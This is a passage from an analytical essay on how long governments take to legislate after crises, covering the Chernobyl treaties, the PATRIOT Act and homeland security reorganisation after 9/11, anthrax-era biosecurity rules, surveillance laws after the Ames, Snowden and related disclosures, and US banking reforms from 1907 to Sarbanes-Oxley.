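Cross-border harm could explain why new treaties followed Chernobyl but not Three Mile Island. It could also explain the weaker response to Fukushima, where most of the fallout went into the Pacific. Another possible explanation for Fukushima is that the treaties on notification, assistance and reactor safety were all in force by 2011, so governments had less left to agree on. Switzerland proposed amending the reactor safety treaty to require stricter reactor design, but in February 2015, almost four years after the accident, the parties adopted a non-binding declaration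 instead.

Like Kingdon's political stream, aligned interests are easy to identify only after the fact. Negotiators in Vienna disagreed about nuclear weapons until the last days of drafting, and Chernobyl counts as a case of alignment largely because they compromised.

Chatham House, the London research institute, lists features that make a crisis likely to bring lasting change. The list overlaps with the five conditions but adds that the harm should fall equally on all the major powers. Chernobyl does not meet that requirement, since the Soviet Union suffered most and the United States hardly at all.

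The evidence for the five conditions is thin. The comparison that proposed them rests on four main cases: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone layer and COVID-19, which led to a Pandemic Agreement only in 2025. It uses these cases partly because people often cite them in debates about AI, and it presents the list of conditions as a rough map rather than a predictive model. Only Chernobyl and the ozone hole led to a binding treaty within three years. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, so four cases cannot show which conditions matter.

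The two Chernobyl delays can be compared more closely because they shared the same accident, institution, cause and harm. The IAEA already had dozens of reactor safety codes and guides by 1986, so the treaty that took eight years did not lack technical material. It required far more of governments with large nuclear industries than a promise to warn their neighbours.

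## September 11 and the anthrax letters

On the morning of 11 September 2001, hijackers from the terrorist group al-Qaeda flew two airliners into the World Trade Center in New York and a third into the Pentagon. A fourth crashed in Pennsylvania, and the attacks killed nearly 3,000 people in total. The US government made every response in the table below, with delays ranging from about an hour to 39 months.

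| Government act | Date | Delay from the attacks | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order for all aircraft to land | 11 September 2001 | About an hour | Existing authority |
| $40 billion emergency spending law | 18 September 2001 | 7 days | Statute |
| White House Office of Homeland Security | 8 October 2001 | 27 days | Existing authority |
| USA PATRIOT Act | 26 October 2001 | 45 days | Statute granting powers |
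| Aviation and Transportation Security Act | 19 November 2001 | 69 days | Statute creating an agency |
| Homeland Security Act | 25 November 2002 | 440 days | Statute merging agencies |
| Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act | 17 December 2004 | 1,193 days | Statute reorganising agencies |

### Aircraft and airports

The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17* explains that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already had a legal duty to regulate the safety and security of civil flying. The agency did not need a new law to ground all flights. Its ban on take-offs that morning was the first nationwide one in American history, according to the National Archives' *Shutting Down the Sky* (2021). The aviation news service AIN (2007) puts the ban at 9:26, forty minutes after the first crash, and quotes the FAA's head, Jane Garvey, as telling Congress that the order for every aircraft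 to land came at 9:45. The commission's final report, in a passage reproduced by 911plus, credits the landing order to Ben Sliney, a manager at the FAA's command centre, who learned from the news at 9:42 that a plane had hit the Pentagon. About 4,500 aircraft then landed safely.

Changing who searched the passengers took longer. Airlines had paid private contractors to screen them. Congress had told the FAA in 1996 to set standards for those companies, but the FAA had still not issued the final rule by the time of the attacks. The Senate voted 100 to 0 on 11 October to make airport screeners federal employees, but House Republican leaders preferred supervised contractors, and the dispute lasted more than a month. The law then gave the new Transportation Security Administration a year to put its own screeners in the airports, so the implementation lag was about five times as long as the enactment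 lag.

### Old proposals in a new law

The PATRIOT Act, which became law 45 days after the September 11 attacks, made it easier for police and intelligence agencies to monitor suspects and share what they learned. The administration sent Congress a proposal after 8 days, both chambers had passed a version 23 days later, and settling the differences took another 14 days. After Sputnik, the Eisenhower administration took 152 days to decide what to propose about space.

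The Justice Department could draft so quickly because it drew on old proposals. *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I* (Wong, 2005) describes how Viet Dinh, who led the drafting, asked investigators and prosecutors around the country what they needed. His staff compiled fifty proposals, most of which had come up before in some form. Many came from the debate over a 1996 anti-terrorism law, including "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone.

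It is hard to say exactly how much of the act was old. On 13 September the Senate had passed an amendment with similar surveillance powers after about half an hour of debate. Wong writes that nearly half of its provisions had cleared the Senate a year and a half earlier, but the senator whose speech he cites said this only of "some". Congress also expanded the administration's draft from about thirty pages to 131, adding measures against money laundering and funding for a system to track foreign students.

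Political support for the proposals had changed more than their text. Senator Patrick Leahy, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, reminded colleagues that Senators John Ashcroft and Orrin Hatch had opposed wider wiretapping powers under President Clinton. In 2001 Ashcroft, now attorney general, demanded such powers within days of the attacks, and Hatch supported him. In Kingdon's terms, the proposals had been ready for years and the attacks created the political conditions for passing them. Officials also found the moment convenient for other plans. The Lawyers Committee for Human Rights reports that Ashcroft issued a directive shortly after the attacks encouraging agencies to withhold more documents from the public, although the department had planned the directive well before them.

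### The steps Congress skipped

The PATRIOT Act's sponsors cut short or skipped nearly all the steps a major US bill normally goes through: comment from the affected agencies, hearings and a committee vote in each chamber, floor debate with amendments, and a conference to reconcile the two chambers' versions if they differ. Dinh's staff did not circulate the draft to other departments. The House Judiciary Committee held a hearing with Ashcroft and approved its own version 36–0, but party leaders replaced it overnight with a text that closely followed the Senate's, and the House passed the new text on 12 October. According to WNYC Studios' *Present at the Creation*, the full Senate Judiciary Committee never handled the bill. The Senate debated its version for about four hours and rejected all three amendments from Russ Feingold, the only senator to vote against it.

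The two parties' leaders negotiated the final text of the USA PATRIOT Act in private, without a formal conference. On 23 October the House debated it for an hour, at night, with no amendments allowed and two copies for each party. Congressional Digest's *Recent Action on the USA PATRIOT Act* (2005) gives the votes as 357 to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate. On 15 October an aide to the Senate majority leader had opened a letter containing anthrax spores, which interrupted the negotiations for about a week. Members who had been shut out of their offices had little chance to read the final text.

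Even this shortened process changed the bill. F. James Sensenbrenner, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, made Ashcroft remove a clause suspending habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. A letter from five committee members, drafted with the American Civil Liberties Union, helped delay the committee's vote into October. Leahy listed ten improvements on the administration's proposal. ACRL's *The USA Patriot Act* records that the American library associations, which had lobbied against parts of the bill, thought the outcome "only modestly changed" from what Ashcroft had asked for. Both had reasons for their views, since Leahy had helped negotiate the bill and the librarians had lost.

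### The case for haste, and the reviews that followed

Ashcroft argued that associates of the hijackers might still be in the country, which nobody could rule out in September 2001, and that every day under the old rules gave terrorists an advantage. Defenders also say that the provisions had already been scrutinised in earlier years, when law enforcement agencies repeatedly asked for them. Wong, a critic of the act, concedes that its opponents were inconsistent when they called the same provisions both untested novelties and familiar bad ideas. But earlier Congresses had rejected several of those ideas, so the old debates do not count in the provisions' favour.

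Ashcroft later defended the act by crediting it with removing the "wall" between criminal and intelligence investigations, which he said had been critical to breaking up an alleged terrorist cell in Portland, Oregon. The Los Angeles Times (2003) pointed out that the case began when a deputy sheriff noticed a group of armed men at target practice and called the FBI. Removing the wall may have helped investigators afterwards, but the case is weak evidence that the law had to pass in October 2001. Rudolph Giuliani, New York's mayor at the time of the attacks, later claimed that the act had received six weeks of intense scrutiny. *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (2005), a law professor's reply published by History News Network, called this historical revisionism, and the record of the House debate supports that view.

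Wong reports that Congress was prepared to grant temporary powers and take its time studying permanent ones, but that the administration declined. The final law instead put a sunset clause on some of the surveillance powers. The Senate's bill had no such clause, the House's set five years, and the compromise was four, so those powers were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress scrutinized the law after passing it. In May 2003, nineteen months after the signing, the House Subcommittee on the Constitution called both Dinh and James Dempsey, a leading critic of the bill, as witnesses. The Belfer Center's *USA PATRIOT Act* describes significant debate over renewing a law that had first passed with very little opposition.

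The debate removed few of the powers. Congress missed its own deadline by more than two months, then in March 2006 made fourteen of the sixteen expiring provisions permanent and renewed the other two until the end of 2009. It kept renewing those two until they expired in March 2020, apart from a lapse of about a day in June 2015 after a spying scandal. A sunset clause can guarantee a second vote, but by then agencies have built their work around the powers and can warn of the danger of losing them.

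Some of the act's most criticised effects came from provisions that had no expiry date. The act made it easier for the FBI to issue national security letters, which demand customer records without a judge's approval. PEN America's *The FBI's Secret Scrutiny*, which reproduces a Washington Post investigation, describes exponential growth in their use and a Connecticut library company that sued for the right to protest a demand in public. In 2006 Congress gave recipients a clearer right to challenge the letters in court. The following year the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had repeatedly misused them, and in 2008 an appeals court struck down part of the secrecy rule. These corrections came four to seven years after the act passed. According to WNYC Studios, Leahy came to think that Feingold had perhaps been right to vote against it.

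### Why reorganisation took longer

New powers for the police and the intelligence agencies take nothing away from any agency, but merging agencies takes staff and money from cabinet departments and oversight from congressional committees, as the armed services' fight against ARPA had shown in 1957. A national commission had recommended a homeland security agency in early 2001, and a House member had introduced a bill that March, but having a proposal ready did not overcome this obstacle.

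President Bush at first preferred a small White House office, which he could create by executive order. He did not propose a department until 6 June 2002, after 268 of the 440 days had passed. The Senate then argued for months about whether the president could override its workers' union and civil service rights, and gave way only after Republicans won control of the Senate in the November elections. The department combined 22 agencies and about 170,000 staff, most of whom moved in March 2003.

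The intelligence reform of December 2004 put a single director over the country's intelligence agencies. Advisers had suggested such a post for decades, but the Pentagon controlled most of the intelligence budget and did not want to give it up. The White House also resisted an independent inquiry into the attacks, so the law creating the 9/11 Commission came 442 days after them. The commission took another 603 days to report. Its ten members, five from each party, presented their findings "without dissent", according to the report's preface. With an election approaching and victims' families lobbying hard, Congress passed the reform quickly, and Bush signed it 148 days after the report.

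Counted from the report, the delay was about the same as for the two quick Chernobyl conventions. The report may have acted as a second shock, though the commission and Congress had largely chosen its date. The commission also asked Congress to simplify its oversight of the new department, which by the commission's count answered to 88 committees and subcommittees, but Congress left most of them in place.

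### The anthrax letters as a separate shock

In September and October 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. The letters infected 22 people and killed five, according to *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a review of federal research on new diseases. Delays here are measured from 4 October, when officials announced the first case in Florida, although they initially thought the infection might be natural.

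| Government act | Date | Delay from 4 October 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| PATRIOT Act limits on who may handle dangerous pathogens | 26 October 2001 | 22 days |
| $2.9 billion bioterrorism spending law | 10 January 2002 | 98 days |
| Bioterrorism Act | 12 June 2002 | 251 days |
| Interim rule on dangerous pathogens | 13 December 2002 | 435 days |
| Project BioShield Act, to buy vaccines and drugs | 21 July 2004 | 1,021 days |
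| Final rule on dangerous pathogens | 18 March 2005 | 1,261 days |

The letters were not the only cause of these acts. In its amendment of 13 September, five days before the first letters were postmarked, the Senate had already asked the attorney general to report on controls over pathogens. The basic scheme was older. In 1995 a microbiologist obtained three vials of plague bacteria by misrepresenting why he wanted them, and the Federal Select Agent Program, which now regulates such purchases, originated in a law that Congress passed the next year. That law covered laboratories that transferred dangerous agents. The Bioterrorism Act extended registration to every facility that possessed them, according to CDC, the federal public health agency.

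Both chambers had passed versions of the Bioterrorism Act by 20 December 2001, 77 days after disclosure. Reconciling them in conference and signing the final bill took another 174 days. The PATRIOT Act's sponsors had settled the same kind of differences in two weeks without a conference, which suggests roughly how much time skipping that step can save.

The agencies put their interim rule into effect on 7 February 2003, four days before the deadline for public comments. The Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2005) reports 36 written comments on the companion rule for agriculture. The government amended the security checks in November 2003 and issued final rules in March 2005, after laboratories had worked under provisional rules for more than two years.

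The rules hampered research. The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports an analysis by Elizabeth Casman's group, which found that every $1 million of funding yielded an average of 17 papers on anthrax before 2002 and 3 afterwards. Funding had grown enormously, and some of it went on new buildings, so regulation is probably not the only reason for the fall. The rules may also have missed the main danger. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the army's laboratory in Fort Detrick, Maryland, who had worked with anthrax legally for years. He died before any trial. Congress had legislated six years before investigators named him, acting before the cause was clear, as governments had with the ozone treaty.

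Funding came much faster than after Sputnik. Fiscal 2002 began three days before the first anthrax case became public, and federal spending on biological weapons prevention and defence nearly quadrupled that year. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) and include military programmes. The figure for the last year is the amount requested.

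| Fiscal year | All biodefence | Without Project BioShield | Department of Health and Human Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1,327 | 1,327 | 324 |
| 2002 | 4,970 | 4,970 | 2,980 |
| 2003 | 5,604 | 5,604 | 4,035 |
| 2004 | 7,206 | 6,321 | 3,704 |
| 2005 | 9,509 | 7,040 | 4,148 |
| 2006 | 6,722 | 6,722 | 4,090 |
| 2007 | 6,222 | 6,222 | 4,044 |
| 2008 | 6,770 | 6,770 | 4,182 |

The 2005 peak is largely an accounting effect, because Congress set aside $5.6 billion for BioShield in advance. Sell and Watson (2013) warn in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* that the amount booked in a year does not show what the programme spent. They also found that 88 per cent of the civilian biodefence budget proposed for 2014 was for programmes with other purposes too, such as preparing hospitals for any epidemic. Agencies had an incentive to describe ordinary disease work as biodefence,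 so relabelling may account for some of the rise. Watson and Watson (2017) note in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* that the government keeps no official total.

By Sell and Watson's count, civilian biodefense spending stayed between about $5.5 billion and $5.9 billion a year from 2006 to 2013, without another attack on the scale of 2001. The exception was 2009, when BioShield received another $2.2 billion. But September 11 had already loosened limits on federal spending before the first anthrax case, and the letters alone might have brought in much less money.

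## Revelations about spying and surveillance

The US has changed its laws faster after revelations of foreign spying than after revelations about its own agencies' surveillance. In the two best-known spy cases of the 1990s, Congress changed the law within eight months of the public learning that a foreign power had been stealing American secrets. After the public learned what US agencies had been collecting, a new law took between two and four years.

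| Disclosure | Response | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest of Aldrich Ames, 21 February 1994 | Counterintelligence law | 14 October 1994 | 235 days |
| Report of Chinese nuclear spying, 6 March 1999 | Law creating a nuclear security agency | 5 October 1999 | 213 days |
| Story on CIA domestic spying, 22 December 1974 | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | 25 October 1978 | 1,403 days |
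| Story on wiretapping without warrants, 16 December 2005 | FISA Amendments Act | 10 July 2008 | 937 days |
| Edward Snowden's disclosures, from 5 June 2013 | USA FREEDOM Act | 2 June 2015 | 727 days |
| | European ruling against Safe Harbor | 6 October 2015 | 853 days |
| | UK Investigatory Powers Act | 29 November 2016 | 1,273 days |

### Two spy cases of the 1990s

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, and ten of the agency's sources died as a result. After his arrest, senators introduced six counterintelligence bills, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Activities of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1995). The committee held a hearing on all six on 3 May, went ahead with the one the administration had requested, and on 12 August attached it to the yearly bill authorising intelligence spending.

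The new law addressed specific failures in the Ames case. The CIA had been slow to tell the FBI of its suspicions, so agency heads now had to notify the bureau immediately of any sign that secrets had reached a foreign power. The CIA had also spent nearly four years investigating Ames's unexplained wealth, so investigators gained access to the financial and travel records of people with security clearances. Agents had carried out a search in the case with only the attorney general's approval. The committee doubted that such searches were constitutional, so the law required a court order for them.

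The administration wanted most of this, which helps explain the speed. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1995* (1994), Senator Alfonse D'Amato pointed out that the committee's bill gave a statutory basis to a structure the president had already set up by directive. The drafters also did not wait for the inquiries to finish. The CIA's inspector general testified on 29 September, seven weeks after the Senate had approved the provisions, and the staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994) eighteen days after Clinton signed them.

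The crime bill of September 1994, which rewrote the provision used against Morris, also restored the death penalty for spying that leads to an agent's death. It became law less than seven months after Ames was arrested, but the timing may be a coincidence, because the Senate had passed a version of the bill three months before the arrest.

The 1999 case began with a suspicion that China had obtained the design of the W88, the most advanced American nuclear warhead. US intelligence had seen the evidence in 1995, and the White House ordered tighter security at the weapons laboratories in February 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. The order, made under existing authority, came about a year before the public knew of the problem. The first press reports appeared in January 1999, but the Carnegie Endowment (2000) dates the scandal from a New York Times story of 6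 March.

Congress had earlier warnings to draw on. *Improving Security at the Department of Energy's Weapons Labs* (Utt, 1999) lists ten critical reports that GAO had issued since 1982. In May 1999 three senators drafted a plan for a separate nuclear weapons agency inside the Department of Energy, but Senate leaders dropped it when the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, threatened to recommend a veto. A presidential advisory board endorsed a similar idea on 15 June. Richardson stopped opposing the idea on 7 July, and the Senate voted 96 to 1 for a version he liked. House and Senate negotiators then wrote a more independent agency into the annual defence bill. Richardson again threatened to recommend a veto, but withdrew the threat nine days before Clinton signed the bill.

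The administration had more success resisting the law after it passed. Clinton told Richardson to do the new administrator's job himself, and the department planned to give its own officials matching posts in the new agency, which was supposed to be separate. The House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Energy National Nuclear Security Administration Implementation Plan* (2000) concluded that this would violate the law. The agency opened on schedule on 1 March 2000, 148 days after the signing, but it had no administrator of its own until that summer.

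Congress had also legislated on an unreliable account of what happened. The reporting and the main congressional inquiry relied on a former official whose testimony was later discredited, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The chief suspect, the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, was never charged with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information eleven months after the law passed, and the judge apologised to him. By October 2000 the investigation had largely turned to the Pentagon and its contractors. The laboratories' security was poor by most accounts, so the reform may have been worthwhile anyway. But Utt thought it would weaken outside supervision of the people responsible for the lapses.

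Much of the similarity between the two delays, 235 and 213 days, probably comes from the calendar rather than a general seven-month rule. Both disclosures came in late winter, and both laws were part of annual bills that Congress tends to finish in the autumn. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had spied for Moscow on and off since 1979, was also arrested in late winter, in February 2001, but the next notable counterintelligence statute came 21 months later. It mainly gave legal standing to an office that Clinton had created before the arrest, and by then September 11 dominated the agenda.

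### From Hersh's story to the 1978 Act

On 22 December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had spied illegally on opponents of the Vietnam War and other dissidents inside the United States. Eight days later President Ford signed a law requiring presidents to report covert operations abroad to Congress. Congress had finished work on the law before the story appeared, so it did not pass the law in response to Hersh's report.

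The first substantive responses were inquiries. Ford appointed a commission 13 days after Hersh's report, and the Senate created an investigating committee under Frank Church after 36 days. Over the next fifteen months, the Church Committee uncovered far more than Hersh had reported, including a programme in which the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had obtained copies of millions of international telegrams. An analyst could reasonably treat these findings as further shocks and measure the response time from a later date.

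President Ford issued an executive order restricting the intelligence agencies on 18 February 1976, two months before the Church Committee's final report. Because the order needed no one else's consent, later presidents could easily replace it, and Carter and Reagan each did so within six years.

Passing a statute took much longer. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups on security grounds, but it did not decide whether this applied to foreign agents, and it invited Congress to set standards. The Ford administration sent Congress a bill on foreign intelligence wiretaps in March 1976, 457 days after Hersh's story. The bill died when that Congress ended. The Carter administration introduced a new bill in May 1977, and the Senate passed it 95–1 in April 1978. The House followed in September, and Carter signed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance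 Act (FISA) on 25 October.

FISA created a court that meets in secret. To wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence, the government generally has to show this court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The agencies accepted limits partly because they wanted legal certainty, since after 1972 nobody knew which wiretaps the courts would uphold. In the end almost no senator opposed the bill, so disagreement over whether to act can't explain most of the 46 months. The committee needed time to find out what the agencies had done, and the executive branch had to agree to rules for work it had long treated as solely the president's responsibility.

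In December 2005 the New York Times reported that the NSA had been bypassing the FISA court since shortly after September 11. Congress took two and a half years to settle the matter with the FISA Amendments Act of 2008, which authorised much of what the newspaper had exposed and gave immunity from lawsuits to the telephone companies that had helped the NSA. The law's main new power, Section 702, lets the NSA collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, even when they are writing to Americans.

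### Snowden and the USA FREEDOM Act

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. The first story, on 5 June 2013, revealed that the NSA was collecting the numbers, times and durations of nearly all Americans' phone calls, though not what people said. The government relied on Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, which let the FBI demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation.

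| Step | Date | Days from 5 June 2013 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| House vote to stop funding bulk phone collection | 24 July 2013 | 49 | Failed, 205–217 |
| Presidential directive | 17 January 2014 | 226 | In force at once |
| House vote on the first USA FREEDOM Act | 22 May 2014 | 351 | Passed, 303–121 |
| Senate vote to take up a stronger version | 18 November 2014 | 531 | Failed, 58–42, with 60 needed |
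| Appeals court ruling | 7 May 2015 | 701 | Programme unlawful |
| Senate vote to take up a new House bill | 23 May 2015 | 717 | Failed, 57–42 |
| Section 215 power expires | 1 June 2015 | 726 | Collection stops |
| USA FREEDOM Act signed | 2 June 2015 | 727 | Passed the Senate, 67–32 |
| Ban on bulk collection applies | 29 November 2015 | 907 | Phone companies keep the records |

In January 2014, President Obama issued a directive that limited the purposes for which agencies could use signals intelligence collected in bulk and gave foreigners some privacy protections. In a speech the same day, he said the NSA would need a judge's approval to search the phone records, except in emergencies. He let the bulk collection continue while officials looked for an alternative. In March he proposed leaving the records with the phone companies, and that became the core of the eventual law.

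The Senate vote to take up the bill in November 2014 fell two votes short. Most Republicans voted no, and several warned that the bill would help the Islamic State, which had seized much of Iraq that summer. Rand Paul, a critic of the NSA, voted no because the bill would have extended Section 215. Republicans had just won control of the next Senate, and its incoming leader, Mitch McConnell, wanted to renew Section 215 unchanged.

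The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorised the phone programme, because Section 215 covered only records "relevant" to an investigation, and the records of everyone's calls did not meet that test. The judges did not order the NSA to stop, because Section 215 was due to expire in three weeks and they preferred to let Congress decide first.

### Disclosure or sunset clause

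Congress had set the expiry date in May 2011, before Snowden's disclosures, when it renewed Section 215 for four years without reform. The public did not yet know about the phone programme, so that renewal is a fair test of what a sunset clause does without a disclosure. Reform also failed in the Senate vote of November 2014, seventeen months after the disclosure, when the expiry was still six months away. That vote is a test of what a disclosure does without an imminent deadline.

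The events of late May 2015 are the best evidence that the expiry date determined when Congress acted. On 23 May the Senate refused to take up the House bill, and a proposal to extend the old powers for two months got even fewer votes. On the evening of 31 May, hours before the deadline, senators voted 77–17 to take up the same House bill. The court ruling and the disclosures had not changed in those eight days. Senator Rand Paul then used Senate rules to delay the final vote past midnight, so the powers lapsed briefly.

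Without Snowden, though, Congress would probably have renewed the power as it had in 2011. After the disclosures and the court ruling, a plain renewal could not pass, and the sunset clause meant that opponents of reform would lose the power if Congress did nothing. The 727 days between Snowden's first story and the law therefore mostly reflect an expiry date that Congress had already set. If he had gone to the press a year earlier, the law might well have passed at the same time, after a delay of three years.

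Snowden's documents exposed surveillance under Section 702 in the same week, but that law was not due to expire until the end of 2017. Congress renewed it in January 2018 for six years with modest changes. In April 2024, almost eleven years after the disclosures, a proposal to require a warrant to search the collected messages for Americans' communications failed in the House on a 212–212 vote, and Congress renewed the law for two more years.

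Section 702 finally lapsed in June 2026, though the surveillance revelations were not the immediate reason. In April, opponents had forced a ten-day extension in place of a long renewal (Guariglia, *Keep Pushing*, 2026). Democrats then turned against another extension after President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) reports that members of both parties helped defeat a temporary renewal.

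Little changed when the deadline passed. The FISA court approves the programme for a year at a time, and collection can continue until the current approval runs out (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). That approval lasts until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). In November 2026, five months after the lapse, supporters were still trying to renew the power before the newly elected Congress took over. They planned to use the annual defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). In 2015, by contrast, the NSA had to shut down its phone programme on the night of the deadline, so a sunset clause seems to force a decision only when the lapse itself stops the surveillance.

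### Responses in Europe

From 2000, the Safe Harbor arrangement let American companies transfer Europeans' personal data to the United States if they promised to follow certain privacy principles. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection regulator 20 days after the first story about Snowden's leaks, arguing that Facebook could not protect his data from the NSA. The regulator refused to investigate, and an Irish court referred the case to the European Court of Justice in 2014. On 6 October 2015 the court struck down the European Commission's decision approving Safe Harbor.

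The court could act on a complaint without waiting for a parliamentary majority, though the litigation took time. Its ruling applied immediately. The Commission had been renegotiating Safe Harbor since late 2013, and it adopted a replacement nine months after the ruling. In July 2020, seven years after the first Snowden story, the court struck down the replacement too because it still found the limits on American surveillance inadequate.

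Snowden's documents also showed that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, was tapping undersea cables and briefly storing much of the traffic. Britain's main surveillance statute, the Investigatory Powers Act, came 42 months later, and a sunset clause again influenced its timing more than the disclosures did. In April 2014 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU rules that required phone and internet companies to keep customers' records. Parliament passed an emergency replacement within a week that July. The opposition obtained a review of surveillance law and an expiry date of 31 December 2016 for the emergency act. The Investigatory Powers Act became law 32 days before that deadline.

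The act confirmed many of the powers that Snowden had exposed, including bulk interception and hacking, and gave them a clearer legal basis. It required a senior judge to approve the most intrusive warrants after a minister had signed them. It also let the government require internet companies to keep records, for up to a year, of the services each customer connects to. The Liberal Democrats, then the junior partner in the governing coalition, had blocked a similar plan in April 2013, six weeks before the first Snowden story.

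## Financial crises and banking law

Four American financial crises since 1900 led to major laws, after delays of eight months to more than six years. A fifth, in 2023, has not led to a reform statute. These crises were failures of money and trust more than of technology, but the 2008 crisis provides an unusually good measure of implementation lag because lawyers counted the resulting rules for years afterwards.

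| Shock | Response | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run on the Knickerbocker Trust, 22 October 1907 | Emergency currency law | 30 May 1908 | 221 days |
| | Federal Reserve Act | 23 December 1913 | 2,254 days (74 months) |
| Stock market crash, 24 October 1929 | Emergency Banking Act | 9 March 1933 | 1,232 days |
| | Securities Act | 27 May 1933 | 1,311 days |
| | Banking Act (Glass–Steagall) | 16 June 1933 | 1,331 days |
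| | Securities Exchange Act | 6 June 1934 | 1,686 days |
| Enron's bankruptcy, 2 December 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 30 July 2002 | 240 days |
| Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | Bank rescue law | 3 October 2008 | 18 days |
| | Dodd-Frank Act | 21 July 2010 | 674 days |
| Failure of Silicon Valley Bank, 10 March 2023 | Guarantee of all its deposits | 12 March 2023 | 2 days |
| | Reform statute | None by early December 2026 | – |

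### The panic of 1907

In October 1907 depositors ran on the Knickerbocker Trust, one of the largest financial companies in New York. The United States had no central bank to lend to it, and the banker J. P. Morgan organised a private rescue of other firms as the panic spread. Liberty Street Economics (2016), a New York Fed blog, estimates that output fell by more than 10 per cent in the recession around the panic, about twice as much as in 2007–08.

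Congress acted seven months after the Panic of 1907, but the Boston Fed's *Financial Reform in the 20th Century* calls that response "feeble". The law of May 1908 let groups of banks issue emergency currency until 1914 and created a National Monetary Commission to study a better solution. The commission's leader, Republican Senator Nelson Aldrich, published a plan in January 1911 and sent Congress the final report a year later, more than four years after the panic.

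By then the Democrats had won the House. According to Chest of Books' *Plan Of National Monetary Commission*, two parties condemned Aldrich's plan in their platforms for the 1912 election, and the victorious Democrats opposed any central bank. They put many of the plan's best features into their own bill, which a House member introduced on 26 June 1913 and President Wilson signed 180 days later. *Origins of the Federal Reserve System*, a working paper from the Cleveland Fed, traces the Federal Reserve's unusual structure to compromises meant to ease each group's fear that another would dominate it.

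The commission therefore probably both delayed the law and made it possible. It took up most of the 74 months, but the new majority could legislate within a year of taking power because the technical work was already done. The delay is longer if counted from an earlier panic. The Minneapolis Fed's *Born of a Panic* describes 1907 as the worst of four national banking panics in 34 years. None of the other three had led to a central bank.

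The regional Reserve Banks opened in November 1914, 328 days after Wilson signed the Federal Reserve Act. War in Europe had set off another financial panic that August. The Treasury responded with emergency currency authorized by a 1908 law, which was available only because the Federal Reserve Act had extended that law by a year.

### The crash of 1929

President Hoover stayed in office for more than three years after the crash, and Congress passed no general reform of banks or stock markets in that time. About 9,000 banks failed between 1930 and 1933. Franklin Roosevelt beat Hoover in November 1932 but could not take office until March 1933, and the banking system nearly collapsed in between. Michigan closed its banks on 14 February 1933, and most other states soon restricted withdrawals.

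Roosevelt took office on 4 March. Two days later he closed every bank in the country, relying on a 1917 law about trade with enemies. Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act in a single day, 9 March, and most members had not seen the text. Holdover officials from Hoover's Treasury had drafted much of it.

Congress had also begun work on the permanent reforms before Roosevelt took office. Senator Carter Glass had spent years on a bill to separate ordinary banking from dealing in securities, and a version passed the Senate in January 1933. Members of Congress had proposed some 150 schemes for insuring deposits since the 1880s. Roosevelt disliked the idea, but Representative Henry Steagall insisted on it, and the bank closures had made it popular. A Senate inquiry into Wall Street, which began under Hoover, made headlines in February 1933 when its counsel, Ferdinand Pecora, questioned the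 head of National City Bank about the bank's sale of bad securities to the public and about his own taxes.

The 1933 laws followed an election, a second shock, an inquiry and old proposals, and the record does not show how much each contributed. The crash did not lead to a law while Hoover was president. The Banking Act came 1,331 days after the crash, but 122 days after Michigan closed its banks. The Securities Exchange Act, which created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), did not follow a comparable emergency. It came 459 days into Roosevelt's term, after heavy lobbying by the stock exchanges.

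### Enron and WorldCom

Enron, an energy trading company, hid its debts in partnerships that its executives ran, and its auditor approved the accounts. Enron went bankrupt on 2 December 2001. In April 2002 the House voted 334 to 90 to pass a bill by Representative Michael Oxley, a Republican. The SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform* describes the bill as creating a new regulator for accountants and banning some of the consulting work that auditors did for the companies they audited. The bill left out the Democrats' proposals on how companies govern themselves.

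In the Democratic-controlled Senate, Paul Sarbanes drafted a stronger bill. The Senate Banking Committee approved it by 17 votes to 4 on 18 June 2002, according to the Congressional Record. One week later the telephone company WorldCom announced that it had found huge accounting irregularities. Its bankruptcy soon replaced Enron's as the largest in American history.

Political resistance gave way quickly. Oxley, who worried about the pace, remarked that "summary executions would get about 85 votes in the Senate right now". The Senate passed the Sarbanes bill unanimously on 15 July, and stocks fell sharply on the day negotiators met to reconcile it with the House version. On 25 July the House approved the final text by 423 to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0, with most of the Sarbanes bill intact.

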